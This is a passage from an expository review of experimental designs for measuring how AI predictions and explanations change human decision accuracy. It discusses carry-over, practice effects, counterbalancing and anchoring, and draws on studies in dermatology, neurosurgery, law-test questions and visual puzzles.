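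Separate groups also prevent *carry-over*, the influence of an earlier condition on how the same person acts in a later one. An analyst who spends an hour reading explanations may keep looking for the same features once the explanations are gone. People who see several displays may also guess what the experiment is about and act accordingly, which is one reason *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) showed each participant a single condition.

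Carry-over is especially likely when a study randomizes cases rather than people, because the same person then sees the AI's output on some cases and not on others. In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge deciding whether to detain defendants before trial saw a risk score only when the case number was even. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that a judge who has the score half the time may ignore it to stay consistent, and so never use it as they would if they always had it.

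Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, calculate how large the resulting error could be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people follow an AI 70% of the time at first and 90% of the time after a long period with its advice on every case. If they have advice on only half of their cases, and this growth is proportional to exposure, they will settle at 80%, which is 10 points lower. If there are two possible answers and the AI is right 80% of the time, following it on ten more cases in a hundred corrects eight wrong answers and makes two right ones wrong, so the experiment understates the AI's long-run effect on accuracy by 6 points. In general, the shortfall is (1 − *p*)(2*a* − 1)*β*, where *p* is the share of cases with AI advice, *a* is the AI's accuracy and *β* is the growth in following under full exposure.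 Here that is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.06.

Mixing the conditions can also overstate how much the AI changes people's decisions. This happens in another of Raji and Liu's models, where people can act on only so many high-risk warnings and follow fewer of them as they see more. The researchers who ran the Wisconsin trial tested whether earlier cases influenced later ones and found no effect. But Raji and Liu point out that the test only reshuffled the order of the cases. Reshuffling doesn't change the judge's average exposure to the scores, so the test could not have detected the effect of that exposure.

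### What separate groups cost

An experiment with separate groups needs more participants than one in which everyone works in every condition. Each person contributes to only one condition, and a group that happens to have more skilled members will do better whatever it is shown. If the same people work in every condition, the researcher can compare each person with themselves, which cancels out differences in ability.

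Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions published between January 2023 and June 2026. The 189 trials that randomised individual people had a median of about 100 decision-makers, who made 25 decisions each. The 52 that randomised decisions had a median of about 28 decision-makers, who made 51 each. Of the trials that randomised people, 124 gave each person a single condition, and the rest put each person through several in random order.

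A difference between group averages also can't show how the effect varies from person to person. If the average effect of the explanations is zero, they may have changed nothing, or they may have helped half of the participants and misled the other half.

In a workplace, people assigned to different conditions may still influence each other. For example, a doctor who hears a colleague complain about the AI may trust it less. In such cases, Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning whole sites to a condition instead of individuals, which further increases the number of people needed.

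Even with separate groups, people's behaviour can change during the experiment. If they make only ten decisions with an explanation, the experiment may mostly measure their reaction to something new. Wang and Baiocchi therefore distinguish the *immediate effect* of receiving AI help for the first time from the *habituation effect*, which is the difference between people who have had the help all along and people who have just received it. To measure both, they propose giving some people the AI throughout and others no AI at all, while the rest gain or lose it at different points. Only 51 of the 274 trials examined whether the effect changed with exposure or lasted after the help stopped.

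### Keeping everything else equal

Random assignment balances only the people, so the cases, the AI's accuracy, the pay, the practice and the feedback still have to be the same in every group. Dropouts can also upset the balance. If impatient people quit because the explanations are long, those who remain in the explanation group are no longer comparable with the other groups.

To equalise the cases, researchers can give everyone the same set or draw a new random sample for each person. A fixed set makes the AI equally accurate for every participant, but the result may depend on a handful of cases. Random samples cover more cases, but the AI will be more accurate for some people than for others.

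### Predicting income and reoffending

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues ran an early, clean experiment with all three conditions. They recruited 300 people online and assigned 50 to each of six groups, one for each combination of two tasks and three conditions. In one task, participants read a short list of facts about a person and judged whether that person's income was above $88,000. In the other, they judged whether a criminal defendant had reoffended within two years. The two possible answers were equally common, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Each participant received $4 and completed ten practice cases and 50 test cases, with feedback after each answer.

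The explanation was an "anchor", a simple rule that names the few facts sufficient for the AI's prediction. Changing the other facts would rarely change the prediction.

Each person's 50 cases were a random sample, so the AI's accuracy varied from person to person. It averaged 83.9% on the income cases and 69.2% on the reoffending cases, with standard deviations between participants of 3.7 and 4.7 percentage points. The average was practically the same in the groups with and without explanations, so the variation favoured neither. A difference between the groups could have badly distorted the comparison, because the AI's accuracy on a person's cases was the strongest predictor of that person's own accuracy. In their later experiment with GPT-4o, Marusich and colleagues gave each person only 20 cases, so the AI's accuracy could vary more between people.

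| Comparison of accuracy | Income | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction against data only | Higher (p < 0.01) | No significant difference |
| Prediction and explanation against data only | Higher (p < 0.001) | No significant difference |
| Prediction and explanation against prediction | No significant difference (p = 0.28) | No significant difference |

On the reoffending task, people working alone were right 63.7% of the time, so even copying every AI prediction would have raised their accuracy by only about 5.5 percentage points.

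Explanations did not detectably change how confident people were or how often they followed the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The explanations may have changed how people described their work. When asked about their strategy, 34 of the 100 people who saw explanations mentioned using the AI, compared with 21 of the 100 who saw only predictions.

Alufaisan and colleagues found that people given explanations clearly did better on the income task than people with no AI. They point out that without the prediction-only group, they could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that explanations improve decisions.

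Alufaisan and colleagues also say that low statistical power was not the reason they found no effect from explanations. This is too strong, because with 50 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of two or three points, though it is good evidence against a large benefit. In the 2021 version, they add that the result may not hold for other data, tasks or explanation methods. They suggest that explanations may help only when the material is highly intuitive, such as hotel reviews or photographs of food.

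### Visual puzzles

Cohen and colleagues used separate groups in two of their three experiments. The other was a small study that revealed each puzzle's answer and explanation step by step. One of the separate-group experiments used RAVEN puzzles, in which a person works out which of eight images completes a pattern. The researchers assigned 100 university students to five groups of 20, and each student solved ten puzzles. One group had no AI, another saw only the AI's answer, and the other three saw the answer with a written explanation, a heatmap of the image areas that most affected the AI's output, or the AI's probability for each option.

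All four groups with AI did significantly better than the unaided group, which scored 24.6%, about twice the rate expected from guessing. The four AI groups did not differ significantly from one another, though the group shown probabilities scored highest, at 60.5%. That group also recovered from 37.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 16.2% for the group that read written explanations, but the differences in recovery among the four groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.055).

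This comparison of formats is weak because the formats came with different puzzles and models. Cohen and colleagues chose the puzzles separately for each condition so that the AI was right on six of the ten every time. The written explanations and their predictions came from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The heatmaps, the probabilities and their predictions came from DCNet, a neural network trained on RAVEN puzzles. The answer-only group saw five predictions from each model.

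DCNet is right on 87.9% of the standard test puzzles, while Claude solved 10 of the 16 puzzles in the step-by-step study. A set on which the model fails four times out of ten is therefore unusually hard for DCNet but about normal for Claude. The two sets may also have differed in difficulty for people, and one model's wrong answers may have been easier to recognize as wrong. Either difference could explain the gap in recovery, and either could also have hidden a real difference in accuracy between formats.

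The evidence that the AI's answer helped is much stronger. The gain was at least 29 points in all four groups, whichever model the answer came from, and a gain of that size is plausible when people alone are right a quarter of the time and the AI is right 60% of the time. Differences between puzzle sets might account for part of it but probably not all. However, the size of the gain depends on the choice of puzzles. The researchers wanted hard ones, and their pool included puzzles that most people in the step-by-step study had got wrong. The AI's answer would have added less on easier puzzles.

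Cohen and colleagues also report a higher figure, 69.5%, for a policy that lets DCNet decide whenever its top two probabilities are more than ten points apart and otherwise keeps the person's answer. No group worked under this policy. The researchers calculated the figure from the answers of the 20 people who saw probabilities, and people might act differently if they knew the AI would sometimes overrule them.

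### Law-test questions

The other experiment gave ten LSAT questions to four groups of 20 students, all with AI help. ChatGPT-5 supplied all the predictions and was right on six questions.

| Display | Agreement with correct AI | Recovery from AI error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
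| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who read ChatGPT-5's explanations were significantly more accurate than each of the other groups, and they were the only group to beat the AI's own 60%. The accuracy formula splits the explanation effect into its two parts:

0.6 × 26.7 + 0.4 × 20.0 = 16 + 8 = 24 points

Two-thirds of the gain therefore came from following correct answers more often, and one-third from correcting wrong ones, which persuasion alone would not explain.

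This result is stronger than the comparison of formats in the puzzle experiment, because the questions, the model and the pay (10 shekels per correct answer) were the same in every condition. The groups were small, and Cohen and colleagues did not calculate beforehand how many people they needed, but the effect was very large and is unlikely to be due to chance. If you picked one person at random from the explanation group and one from any other group, the person with explanations would score higher at least 70% of the time.

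The rise in recovery is less certain. The paper reports the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, probably because of a copying error, so the strength of the evidence for a difference in recovery is unclear. The recovery rates also depend on only four questions. With 20 people per group, 27.5% is 22 correct answers out of 80 and 47.5% is 38. If ChatGPT-5's explanation was obviously bad on one or two of those questions, recovery could be much lower on a different set of errors. Adding questions, rather than participants, would solve this problem.

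The experiment also can't show why the explanations helped. The prompt asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences about each answer option. If participants read comments on every option, the comments could have helped them find the right answer even when the AI had chosen a wrong one. The students studied science and technology subjects, and the researchers required good English but did not test it. A plain restatement may also have helped anyone reading a difficult argument in a second language, whatever the AI's answer was. A group that read a neutral summary of equal length would have helped to test this.

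Marusich and colleagues found no such gain from language-model explanations. This may be because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument about it, while a few facts about a student aren't enough to determine whether that student passed. But this is a guess, since the models and participants also differed.

### The law-test result with a more accurate AI

Cohen and colleagues fixed the AI's accuracy at 60% so that participants would meet plenty of errors. Many organisations would use an AI only if it were right more often. If people agreed with correct answers and recovered from wrong ones at the same rates as in the experiment, an AI that was right 90% of the time would give these results:

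| AI accuracy | People with the answer | People with the answer and explanation | Explanation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (measured) | 48.5% | 72.5% | +24 points |
| 90% (calculated) | 59.0% | 85.0% | +26 points |

The explanation effect hardly changes, but people with explanations go from scoring 12.5 points above the AI to scoring 5 points below it. At these rates, they would beat the AI only if its accuracy were below about 81%. The finding that people with explanations outperformed the AI therefore depends much more on the researchers' choice of questions than the explanation effect does.

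However, people would probably behave differently with a better AI. In Raji and Liu's "low trust" model, people follow an AI less as they notice more of its errors. An AI that is wrong on four questions out of ten gives them good reason to be wary, if they notice. If the answer-only group agreed with a 90% accurate AI's correct answers 80% of the time instead of 62.5%, their accuracy would be 74.8%, and the explanation effect would shrink to about 10 points. The group with explanations already agreed with correct answers 89.2% of the time, so it had much less room to improve.

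Recovery might also fall, because people may overlook rare AI errors as radiologists overlook rare cancers. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same effect of rarity among people labelling images. Even if recovery in the explanation group dropped from 47.5% to 20%, accuracy would fall by less than 3 points. But the drop would matter a great deal to a hospital that keeps a doctor involved to catch the AI's mistakes. An experiment could measure recovery at the realistic error rate, but each participant would have to answer 40 questions to see four errors.

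## Showing the same people every condition

When participants have to be experts, researchers often can't recruit enough of them to form a separate group for each condition. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of an AI's output on medical images. The median study had 10 clinicians, which would leave three or four people for each of three conditions. Researchers therefore often put the same experts through every condition, which also keeps most of the differences in ability between them from affecting the comparison.

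The drawback is that people get better with practice, tire, remember cases and carry habits over from one display to the next, and any of these changes can be mistaken for an effect of the display. How serious this is depends on whether people finish a set of cases in one condition before starting the next, or see the AI's help step by step on each case.

### The same skin images in three phases

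In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues asked clinicians to judge magnified photographs of skin lesions. Each lesion was either a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). The 116 participants who finished, nearly all dermatologists or dermatology residents, worked without AI in phase 1, saw the AI's diagnosis in phase 2, and saw the diagnosis with an explanation in phase 3. The explanation named the features the AI had detected, such as "grey patterns", and outlined them on the photograph.

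The outcome measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of nevi that a person gets right. It was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanation. The 6.1-point gain from the diagnosis was highly significant, but the further 0.9-point gain from the explanation was not significant (p = 0.34).

Clinicians agreed with the AI 79.5% of the time when they saw explanations and 77.1% when they didn't. This 2.4-point rise was statistically significant, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 4.2 points. Showing every clinician every condition made the estimate more precise. The published figures suggest that if the same 116 clinicians had been split into two groups, the interval would have extended about four points either side of the estimate, and a 2.4-point rise could easily have been due to chance. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from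 63.0% without explanations to 67.9% with them, but this rise was not significant.

Confidence and trust, both rated from 1 to 10, also rose significantly when the explanations were added. The paper reports increases of 12% and 18%, but the average ratings rose only from about 7.5 to 7.8 for confidence and from 6.7 to 7.0 for trust, or roughly 3.5% each. The larger figures are probably averages of the percentage changes for individual images. Such averages exaggerate growth, because a rise from 2 to 4 counts as +100% but a fall from 4 to 2 counts as only −50%.

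Everyone went through the phases in the same order, with at least two weeks between them. They saw the same lesions in the same sequence each time, although the researchers did not tell them so. By phase 3, nearly all of them had already judged each lesion twice and seen the AI's diagnosis of it once. The small changes between phases 2 and 3 may have come from the explanations, from practice, or from seeing the same diagnosis a second time. Professional experience may also have contributed to the changes over the whole study, since phase 1 ran from July to October, phase 3 took place in December, and 33 of the participants were residents.

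The task also changed between phases. In phase 1, clinicians had to choose the features that supported their diagnosis from a list and mark them on the image. The explanations in phase 3 used the same list, so phase 1 also trained clinicians to read them. A clinician without that training might have benefited less from the explanations. Marking the features may also have made clinicians diagnose more carefully in phase 1, in which case the measured effect of the score is too small.

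Phase 3 also showed how certain the AI was, by describing the evidence for a feature as strong or weak. Phase 2 did not, so the measured effect of the explanation includes the effect of this information. The information probably accounts for little of the rise in confidence, which was 0.28 points on lesions where the AI was certain and 0.22 points where it was not.

Chanda and colleagues showed one lesion twice in each set of 15 images to measure how consistently a person answered within a phase. This can't show how much people would have improved from one phase to the next if the display had stayed the same.

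### A second melanoma study

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports an eye-tracking study in which 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 lesions, first with the AI's diagnosis and later with the diagnosis and an explanation. Adding the explanation raised balanced accuracy significantly, from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). The study had no unaided phase, so it can't show what the AI's diagnosis alone contributed.

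Everyone again went through the conditions in the same order and saw the same images in the same sequence. The pause between readings was at least two weeks and averaged three. The significance test shows that the rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't rule out other causes of improvement on the second reading.

The researchers acknowledge that the first reading may have influenced the second, but they consider a large influence unlikely because doctors in earlier studies were poor at recognising medical images they had seen before. Those studies used radiological images rather than photographs of skin. A dermatologist who has forgotten every lesion may still have become used to the task, the screen or the kinds of mistake the AI makes.

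The eye-tracking researchers explain the difference from the 2024 result by noting that their AI was more accurate and showed only its most confident explanation, and that participants no longer had to rate their confidence and trust. The timing of the explanations may also matter, since they came at the third reading of the lesions in 2024 but at the second in the eye-tracking study. People often improve most at the start of a new task, so the explanation effect measured in the later study may include more improvement from practice.

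The eye movements suggest that the dermatologists looked at the explanations. On cases where they agreed with the AI, their eyes paused on an average of 16.7 points with an explanation and 14.2 without one. People answering from memory would probably have looked around less. However, the screen with the explanation also had more to look at.

### How practice can pass for an explanation effect

Suppose that accuracy would be 66% with the data alone and 70% with the score, and that the explanation adds nothing. Suppose also that everyone improves by two points per phase simply through practice. (These numbers are invented.)

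| | Phase 1: data only | Phase 2: data and score | Phase 3: data, score and explanation | Score effect | Explanation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without practice | 66% | 70% | 70% | +4 points | 0 |
| With practice | 66% | 72% | 74% | +6 points | +2 points |

With a fixed order, a practice gain of *g* points per phase adds *g* to both the score effect and the explanation effect, and 2*g* to the total effect. Recruiting more people doesn't remove this bias, because they all improve in the same way. It only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong estimate.

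If practice added two points per phase in the melanoma studies, the true explanation effect would have been −1.1 points in the 2024 study and +0.8 points in the eye-tracking study. Neither study measured the practice gain, so it could have been smaller or larger. Fatigue or boredom would lower scores in later phases and could hide a real benefit.

Participants sometimes suspect that practice has improved their performance. *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Significantly Improves Gleason Grading of Prostate Biopsies by Pathologists* (2020) reports a survey of 14 pathologists who had graded prostate cancers with AI help. Three expected to have done better because they were more used to the online viewer, and two because of the AI. Their answers make familiarity with the software a plausible rival explanation for any improvement, though they don't show what caused it.

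Practice also affects speed, and the effect may differ between conditions. Ophthalmology 360, an eye-care news site, summarised an experiment in which doctors checked images for eye damage caused by diabetes. The doctors got faster over time in all three conditions, but most when they had both the AI's grades and a heatmap. A short experiment may therefore overstate how much time an explanation adds for someone who uses it every day.

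### Changing the cases and the order

The usual precaution is a *washout*, a pause between phases that gives people time to forget the cases. It doesn't remove skills they learned in earlier phases, and a long pause gives them more time to learn elsewhere.

Using new cases in each phase solves the memory problem. The new cases may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the researcher should rotate the sets, giving some people set 1 with the data alone and others set 1 with the explanation. New cases do not remove the effects of practice. The fraud experiments, for example, used new payments for every condition but kept the conditions in a fixed order, so practice could still have affected the results.

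*Counterbalancing* deals with practice by varying the order. With two conditions, half the participants get the score first and the explanation second, and the other half get the reverse. If the true explanation effect is 4 points and practice adds 2 points to whichever condition comes second, the first half shows a difference of 4 + 2 = 6 points and the second half 4 − 2 = 2 points. The average is 4, the true effect.

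With three conditions, researchers can use a *Latin square*, an arrangement in which every condition appears once in each row and once in each column. The square below uses the invented accuracies from above, including the practice gain of two points per phase.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Data only: 66% | Score: 72% | Explanation: 74% |
| Group 2 | Score: 70% | Explanation: 72% | Data only: 70% |
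| Group 3 | Explanation: 70% | Data only: 68% | Score: 74% |

The averages are 68% for data only, 72% with the score added and 72% with the explanation added as well. All three are two points too high, but the differences between them are right, at 4 points for the score and zero for the explanation.

This works only if carry-over is small. In the square, the data-only phase comes directly after the explanation phase in two of the three groups. Suppose people who have just used explanations do 3 points better in the next phase because they have learned what to look for. The data-only average then rises to 70%, and the score effect appears to be 2 points instead of 4.

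Using all six orders spreads this carry-over more evenly. The explanation phase then comes directly before the data-only phase in two orders and directly before the score phase in two others, which raises both averages by one point. The score effect is correct again at 4 points, but the explanation effect comes out at −1 because the explanations have improved results in the conditions they are compared with. No arrangement of orders can fully remove this carry-over, so separate groups are better if it is likely to be large.

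Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinical Value of Explainable Deep Learning for Diagnosing Fungal Keratitis*, applied the same idea to cases instead of phases. Nine ophthalmologists (three experts, three competent readers and three novices) looked for threads of fungus in 1,089 microscope images of infected corneas. Each ophthalmologist read every image only once, so nobody could remember one from an earlier reading. They read a third of the images unaided, a third with the AI's probabilities, and a third with the probabilities and two heatmaps. The three readers at each level saw a given image in different conditions, so every condition covered the same images.

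Average accuracy was 89.4% unaided, 93.3% with the probabilities and 94.2% with the heatmaps. Xu and colleagues conclude that readers did better with explanations than with the AI's output alone. However, the significance tests they report for accuracy compare each kind of help with no help, so they don't show whether the 0.9-point difference between probabilities and heatmaps is statistically significant. Carry-over is also possible, because a reader who learned from a heatmap where to look could use that knowledge on an unaided image.

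Another remedy is to repeat the data-only phase at the end, with new cases. In the invented example, people would score 72% in a fourth phase without AI, six points more than in phase 1. Spread over the three steps between phases, that is a practice gain of two points per phase, which the researcher can subtract from the other results. But the calculation assumes that people improve steadily, and it can't separate ordinary practice from lasting lessons learned from the AI. The researcher could measure practice separately by adding a small group that works with only the data in every phase.

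### Why the data-only phase often comes first

Many researchers put the data-only phase first for everyone, even though the measured effect of the score then includes any effect of practice. This is reasonable because carry-over is likely to be greater in the other order. People who start unaided bring a little practice to the AI phase, while people who start with AI help may later reuse its answers, if the cases are the same, or its approach to the cases.

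A hint of this appears in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022), where doctors classified brainwave recordings with and without AI, in two stages two weeks apart. They were right 71% of the time with AI and 47% without it. All seven who answered a survey felt that the stage with AI had improved their ability to identify the patterns, while only three felt this about the stage without it. Nobody had received feedback on their answers. The doctors may have misjudged their progress, but if they were right, an unaided phase after the AI phase would no longer have measured the skill they had before using AI.

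Starting with the data alone also matches what happens when a hospital introduces a new AI system. The doctors have already worked without it, and the hospital wants to know how using it will change their performance.

A sensible compromise is to put the data-only phase first and randomise the order of the other two. In the invented example, half of the participants would then score 72% with the score and 74% with the explanation, and the other half would score 74% and 72%. Both conditions average 73%, so the design correctly estimates the explanation effect as zero. It estimates the score effect as 7 points instead of 4, because that difference still includes the gain from practice. The design works well when the main question is what the explanation adds, as long as people who see the explanations first don't carry much over to the score phase.

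### Revealing the AI's help step by step

Researchers can avoid long pauses by having people judge each case several times in a row. A participant answers from the data, sees the AI's prediction and may change the answer, then sees the explanation and may change it again. This leaves hardly any time for practice between answers.

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues contacted 236 eligible people and showed every condition to the 35 who took part, all neurosurgeons in Canada and most of them residents. Each surgeon viewed up to 25 brain scans in a random order and decided whether a tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of glioma, or a lower grade. The AI was right on 22 of the 25 scans, and the explanation was a colour map of the regions that most influenced its prediction.

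The surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% after they saw the prediction and 88.5% after they saw the colour map. The first rise was significant (p = 0.002) and the second was not (p = 0.35).

Because every decision has a "before" and an "after", this design shows exactly where an effect comes from:

Explanation effect = (changes from wrong to right − changes from right to wrong) ÷ number of decisions

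After seeing the prediction, the surgeons changed 44 of 759 decisions, 36 correctly and 8 incorrectly, for a net gain of 28 correct decisions, or 3.7 points. After seeing the colour map, they changed 13 decisions, 9 correctly and 4 incorrectly, for a gain of 0.7 points. The 3.7-point gain from the score is smaller than the 5.2 points in the averages. This may be because six surgeons stopped early, some after only two or three scans, and the averages give them the same weight as those who finished.

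The published counts also give the two rates that make up accuracy.

| | Alone | After the prediction | After the colour map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was right | 86.0% | 91.3% | 91.9% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 56.2% | 47.2% | 48.3% |
| Right over all decisions | 82.5% | 86.2% | 86.8% |

Seeing the AI's prediction made the surgeons more likely to give its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. Adding the colour map hardly changed how often they agreed with the AI in either case. After seeing the map, surgeons abandoned three wrong answers they had shared with the AI, but also two right ones.

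Ud Din and colleagues nevertheless count this experiment among those in which explanations improved decisions, citing the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, which is the total effect. Elsewhere in the review, they correctly say that the explanation made no significant difference beyond the prediction.

### Sticking to an earlier answer

One weakness of the reveal design is that people have already committed to an answer by the time they see the explanation. Their first judgment may pull later ones towards it, an effect called *anchoring*. They may also want to appear consistent, and changing an answer means admitting that the last one was wrong.

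The glioma results fit this account. The surgeons' first answer differed from the AI's in 144 decisions. The AI was right in 94 of these and the surgeon in 50, yet the surgeons kept their own answer 100 times. Some of this was good judgment, since they switched to the AI's answer in 38% of the cases where it was right and only 16% of those where it was wrong. But they might have followed the AI more often if they had seen its prediction before forming a view. We can't tell, because the study had no group that saw everything at once.

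By the last step, many surgeons also had little interest in the explanation. Before showing each colour map, Jin and colleagues asked whether the surgeon wanted to check it. About two-thirds of the surgeons said yes for fewer than 30% of the scans, and five never said yes. Surgeons were more likely to want the map when they disagreed with the AI.

Cohen and colleagues used the same three steps in their small study of students solving visual puzzles. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy by 13 points, and adding the explanation raised only confidence. The gain from the AI's answer was much smaller than in their experiment with separate groups, where it was 29 points or more. Anchoring would predict this difference, but the puzzles and the AI's accuracy also differed between the two experiments.

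The students were more likely to keep answers they felt sure of. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time if they had rated their confidence 1 out of 5, and 36% of the time if they had rated it 5. The link between confidence and switching remained after Cohen and colleagues controlled for whether the first answer and the AI's were right. This suggests that people held on to confident answers even when they shouldn't have. It doesn't prove anchoring, because it makes sense to give more weight to an answer you have good reasons for, even if it turns out to be wrong.

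The rule for ending each block of puzzles also affects what the accuracies mean. Each student did up to eight puzzles with written explanations and up to eight with heatmaps, but a block ended once the student's first answers had differed from the AI's on four puzzles. This saved time and guaranteed some disagreement. It doesn't bias the comparison between steps, since each puzzle counts at every step. However, the results come from a mix of cases with unusually frequent disagreement, and explanations might have a larger or smaller effect in an ordinary mix.

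Asking the same question three times can also have the opposite effect to anchoring, because participants may take the repetition as a hint that their last answer was wrong and change it. Their confidence might rise at the third step just because they have spent longer on the case. A control group that answers a third time without seeing anything new would show how much of the change comes from the repetition.

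The design also doesn't prevent carry-over between cases. A participant's data-only answer is truly unaided only in the first case, because by the tenth they have already seen nine explanations. Some participants may also put less effort into their first answer to each case because they know help is coming. Researchers can discourage this by paying for accuracy at one randomly chosen step instead of only for the final answer.

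A reveal experiment measures how people revise a decision after they get an explanation. They might behave differently if they saw the data, score and explanation together from the start. The reveal design suits a hospital where radiologists must record their own opinion before they open the AI's report. If the AI's result and explanation appear with the scan, showing the conditions in separate phases or to separate groups better predicts what radiologists will do.

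### An unaided answer, then one kind of help

In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025), medical geneticists looked at 18 photographs of children's faces and chose between five genetic syndromes and "unaffected". Everyone judged each face unaided, then again with the AI's help. The study randomly assigned the geneticists to two groups at the outset. One group of 18 saw only the AI's probabilities, while the other 13 also saw a heatmap and a chart of how much the eyes, nose and mouth had mattered.

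The researchers then compared how much each group improved:

Explanation effect = (aided − unaided accuracy in the explanation group) − (aided − unaided accuracy in the score group)

Subtracting the unaided answers removes much of the chance difference in skill between two small groups. It also reduces the effect of practice, as long as both groups learn at the same rate. Because the prediction and the explanation appear together, nobody has to revise an answer they just gave based on the prediction alone.

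Compared with data only, accuracy rose by 5.6 points when participants saw the probabilities and by 3.1 points when they also saw the explanation, so the estimated effect of the explanation was −2.5 points. With so few participants, the uncertainty is about nine points either way, so the experiment can't rule out a useful benefit or substantial harm. Participants were hard to find. Sümer and colleagues invited 124 geneticists and note that few clinicians know these rare conditions.

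The AI was right on two-thirds of the faces. On those, participants' accuracy rose by 19.0 points with the probabilities alone and 14.6 with the explanation. On the rest, it fell by 21.3 and 20.5 points, respectively. The confidence results were more encouraging, because with the explanation, confidence rose more when the AI was right and fell more when it was wrong. However, the researchers did not show that these differences were more than chance.

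Both groups were still revising an earlier answer. If anchoring made both equally reluctant to change their answers, it could shrink the difference between them without favouring either. Each geneticist received only one kind of help, so there was no carry-over between the two kinds.

The table compares the main designs.

| Design | Differences in skill | Practice and fatigue | Memory of cases | Carry-over between conditions | Anchoring on an earlier answer |
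|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | Left to chance, so many people needed | Similar in every group | None | None | None |
| Phases in a fixed order, same cases | Mostly cancel out | Mixed with both effects | Likely, though less after a washout | Mixed with the effects | Possible if people remember their answers |
| Phases in a fixed order, new cases | Mostly cancel out | Mixed with both effects | None | Mixed with the effects | None |
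| Counterbalanced phases, rotated cases | Mostly cancel out | Average out | None | Shared between conditions but still present | None |
| Data only first, then the other two in random order, new cases | Mostly cancel out | Mixed with the score effect only | None | Possible between the last two phases | None |
| Step-by-step reveal | Mostly cancel out | Small within a case | Complete, since the case stays in view | From earlier cases | Strong |
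| Unaided answer, then one kind of help | Largely cancel out | Similar in both groups | Complete, since the case stays in view | None between the two kinds of help, but possible from earlier cases to unaided answers | Present in both groups |

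## Sample size and statistical tests

In all of these designs, the researcher has to judge whether the difference between two conditions is larger than chance would produce. The most common mistake is to compare the score condition and the score-plus-explanation condition each with the data-only condition, instead of with each other. The researcher finds that people who see the score and the explanation do significantly better than people who see only the data, finds that people who see the score alone do not, and concludes that the explanation worked.

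Suppose a hypothetical experiment has 1,000 independent decisions in each condition, and accuracy is 70% with the data alone, 73.5% with the data and score, and 74.5% with the data, score and explanation. When two conditions are compared, the p-value is the chance of getting a difference in accuracy at least as large as the observed one if the displays had no effect.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval | p-value |
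|---|---|---|---|
| Score against data only | +3.5 points | −0.4 to 7.4 | 0.08 |
| Score and explanation against data only | +4.5 points | 0.6 to 8.4 | 0.02 |
| Score and explanation against score | +1.0 point | −2.8 to 4.8 | 0.61 |

At the usual 5% level, the total effect is significant and the score effect is not. But the explanation added only one point, which could easily be chance. Only a direct comparison between the score condition and the score-plus-explanation condition tests the explanation's effect.

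When the groups are equally large, subtracting the score effect from the total effect gives the explanation effect, even when each is measured in standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of a difference's chance variation. The total effect is 2.25 standard errors and the score effect is 1.74, so the explanation effect is about 0.5. Andrew Gelman points out in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) that even p = 0.2 and p = 0.005 are only about 1.5 standard errors apart. If those were the p-values for the score effect and the total effect, the direct test of the explanation would give p = 0.13.

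Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) include this error in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found that when biologists needed to know whether a treatment affected males and females differently, they tested the difference directly only 29% of the time. It also cites an analysis of neuroscience articles that found the error in about half of those with a suitable design.

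In the 2021 fraud experiment, Jesus and colleagues found that analysts were faster with each explanation method than with the data alone, and wrote that explanations "carry a significant speed up". But the experiment also had a score-only condition, which was the right comparison for measuring what explanations add. The score alone had already produced the speed-up, and none of the explanations changed decision times significantly compared with it.

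A large medical trial shows how easily a change in sample size could produce the error. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to judge how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to have caused a patient's breathing failure. All the clinicians first judged two cases without AI, then saw cases with a model's predictions. A random half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations. With a standard model, accuracy rose above the unaided baseline by 2.9 percentage points with predictions alone (95% interval 0.5 to 5.2) and by 4.4 points with predictions and explanations (2.0 to 6.9).

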